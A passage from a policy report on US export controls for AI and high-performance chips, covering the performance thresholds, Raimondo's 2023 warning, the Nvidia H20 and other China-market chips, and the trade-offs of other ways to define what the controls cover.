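Some critics have wanted a better number, while others have rejected numbers altogether. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that neither MTOPS "nor any other parameter" was an adequate measure of a computer's performance, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. By the time he left office, Clinton also supported ending the computer controls because he thought they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them.

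Some people in the computer industry doubted that a better test would solve the problem. They told GAO that companies would never agree on a benchmark and that designers could get around any benchmark the government chose. Nvidia's products for China support the second claim, at least for limits calculated from a chip's specifications.

In *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (2023), Gupta and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that no single set of limits suits every kind of AI model. They compared transformers, the models behind chatbots, with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Fast data transfer matters for transformers because they do relatively little arithmetic for each byte they read, while convolutional networks do much more, so arithmetic speed matters. A manufacturer can therefore make a chip that is very good for one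 kind of model and still stay under limits that BIS chose with another kind in mind.

Their example was the WSE-2, a chip the size of a dinner plate made by the American company Cerebras. It keeps its data on one piece of silicon, so it has less need for a fast link to other chips. Gupta and Reddie wrote that it was below the 2022 limits. They wrongly treated the rule's two main conditions as alternatives, although a chip had to meet both to be controlled. Correcting this strengthens their point, because a slow link alone was then enough to keep a very fast chip out of 3A090. BIS dropped the interconnect condition a month later, which closed that gap, but the H20 soon confirmed their broader point about different kinds of work.

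Gupta and Reddie recommended finer limits for particular kinds of AI work and suggested using MLPerf, a set of public speed tests. These tests might have shown how useful the H20 was for running models. But they would need constant upkeep, and companies could tune their chips or software to score badly. Gupta and Reddie proposed that companies submit competitive results before they could get a licence, but this would help only if BIS could tell when a company's scores were deliberately low.

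### Raimondo's warning

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let Chinese customers use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day," according to PC Gamer.

The warning weakens the main argument for a numerical limit. If BIS may restrict a chip as soon as it appears, a manufacturer that stays below the published limit knows that its chip is legal today but not whether it will stay legal. Two similar chips could also be treated differently because of their makers' motives. Nvidia's A10 is half a per cent under the density limit of 3.2, but it came out two years before BIS wrote that limit. The L20 is slightly further under the limit, but Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after the limit existed, so only the L20 fits Raimondo's description of a redesigned chip.

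BIS did not act as quickly as Raimondo had promised. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D later in the month of her warning, and there is no public sign that BIS ever restricted it. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, about 16 months after the warning and under a different president. BIS may have thought the RTX 4090D less dangerous, since Raimondo's warning was about chips that enabled AI, not every chip near the limit. But manufacturers could reasonably have concluded that they had much longer than a day before BIS would restrict a new chip.

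A credible warning would still have some value, because a company that expects to lose its sales soon after launch has less reason to spend money on a chip for China. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 shows how expensive a late restriction can be. But a careful company might also give up on harmless products or ask BIS about every new one. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what else it considers, such as memory bandwidth, and by ruling on designs before production.

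### What the alternatives need

Other ways of defining what a rule covers avoid some of these problems, but each depends on something that the government may not have.

| Way of defining the scope | What it needs | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Named products | Officials who review each new product in time | Change the product or its name |
| Intended market | Real differences between consumer and data-centre products | Use consumer products in data centres |
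| End use or buyer | Exporters who know their customers, and inspections abroad | Use front companies or resell |
| Total quantity | A running count for each buyer or site | Divide purchases among companies or sites |
| Private letters | Good intelligence and a short list of suppliers | Buy from a company without a letter |
| Limits that rise on a schedule | A forecast of hardware and a clear goal | Wait for the next increase |

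**A list of named products** would have let BIS restrict the H100 without touching the RTX 4090. Such a list works best when there are few manufacturers and they rarely launch new chips. BIS would have to add each new version, and a chip from an unknown designer would be uncontrolled until officials heard about it. In 2000, the government's advisers considered a simpler classification, based on the number of processors in a computer, but found that the industry didn't agree on what a processor was. The tariff bands of January 2026 are defined by numbers but come close to listing specific products.

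Exporters can easily apply a test of intended market by looking at a product's features and advertising. In 2023, this test exempted most gaming cards from the controls. But buyers can use a card in ways the manufacturer didn't intend, as Chinese workshops did when they turned RTX 4090s into server cards. The test is therefore most useful when the consumer version lacks something that a data centre needs and a workshop cannot add.

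**Controls on the end use or buyer** address the real concern most directly, since the same computer can serve a weather office or a weapons laboratory. They also require the most information. GAO's *Export Controls*, an earlier report on the 1996 rules, found that exporters had trouble telling civilian from military buyers in China and sent the government incomplete records.

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules. A Chinese military research institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. Russia moved its computers to a civilian centre after two years of negotiations, and the Sun computer went back to the United States. But the US government discovered both cases only after the computers had been delivered. China did not allow inspections until 1998, and by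 January 2002 the US government had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

GAO's approval figures suggest that screening was uneven. Of the computers approved for India, 70 per cent had needed a licence because the buyer or use might be sensitive, compared with 2.5 per cent of those approved for China. Sensitive buyers and uses may have been rarer in China, but the gap is at least as likely to reflect the difficulty of identifying military buyers there.

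**A limit on total quantity**, such as the 12 million TPP limit that BIS introduced in November 2026, deals directly with clusters, which limits on single products cannot do. To enforce the limit, officials have to know which purchases or sites belong together, and a company has a reason to make them look separate. The limit also has the weaknesses of the unit it uses, and TPP leaves out memory speed.

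**Private letters** are the only one of these tools that could work almost as fast as Raimondo's "very next day", because they let officials restrict a product before working out a general rule. They are practical while a few American companies supply most of the chips. But because the terms are private, the public can't check whether officials treat competing products alike. A letter is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure until BIS publishes a rule than as a permanent limit.

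Raising the limits on a schedule would keep them from falling behind as chips improve. Gupta and Reddie proposed that the Commerce Department update its thresholds every two years and reconsider what it measures every five. Separate reviews make sense because a measure can become outdated even when its threshold keeps up with the market. BIS already has a schedule for raising the limit in its transistor-count test, but not for raising the TPP limit.

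Regulators could tie a limit to an index so that it adjusts without a forecast. Researchers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested tying computer limits to processors already in mass production, with a review every six months. Others suggested using the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, so that only machines fast enough to make the list might need a licence. A US official objected that an index based on sales would have nothing to do with national security.

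The objection is fair if a certain amount of computing power is dangerous regardless of how much other countries have, because then BIS should not raise the limit just because Nvidia makes faster chips. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, a rising limit makes more sense, but officials would have to decide how far behind. They could not base a schedule for raising the limit on their stated aim in 2022, which was to keep as large a lead as possible.
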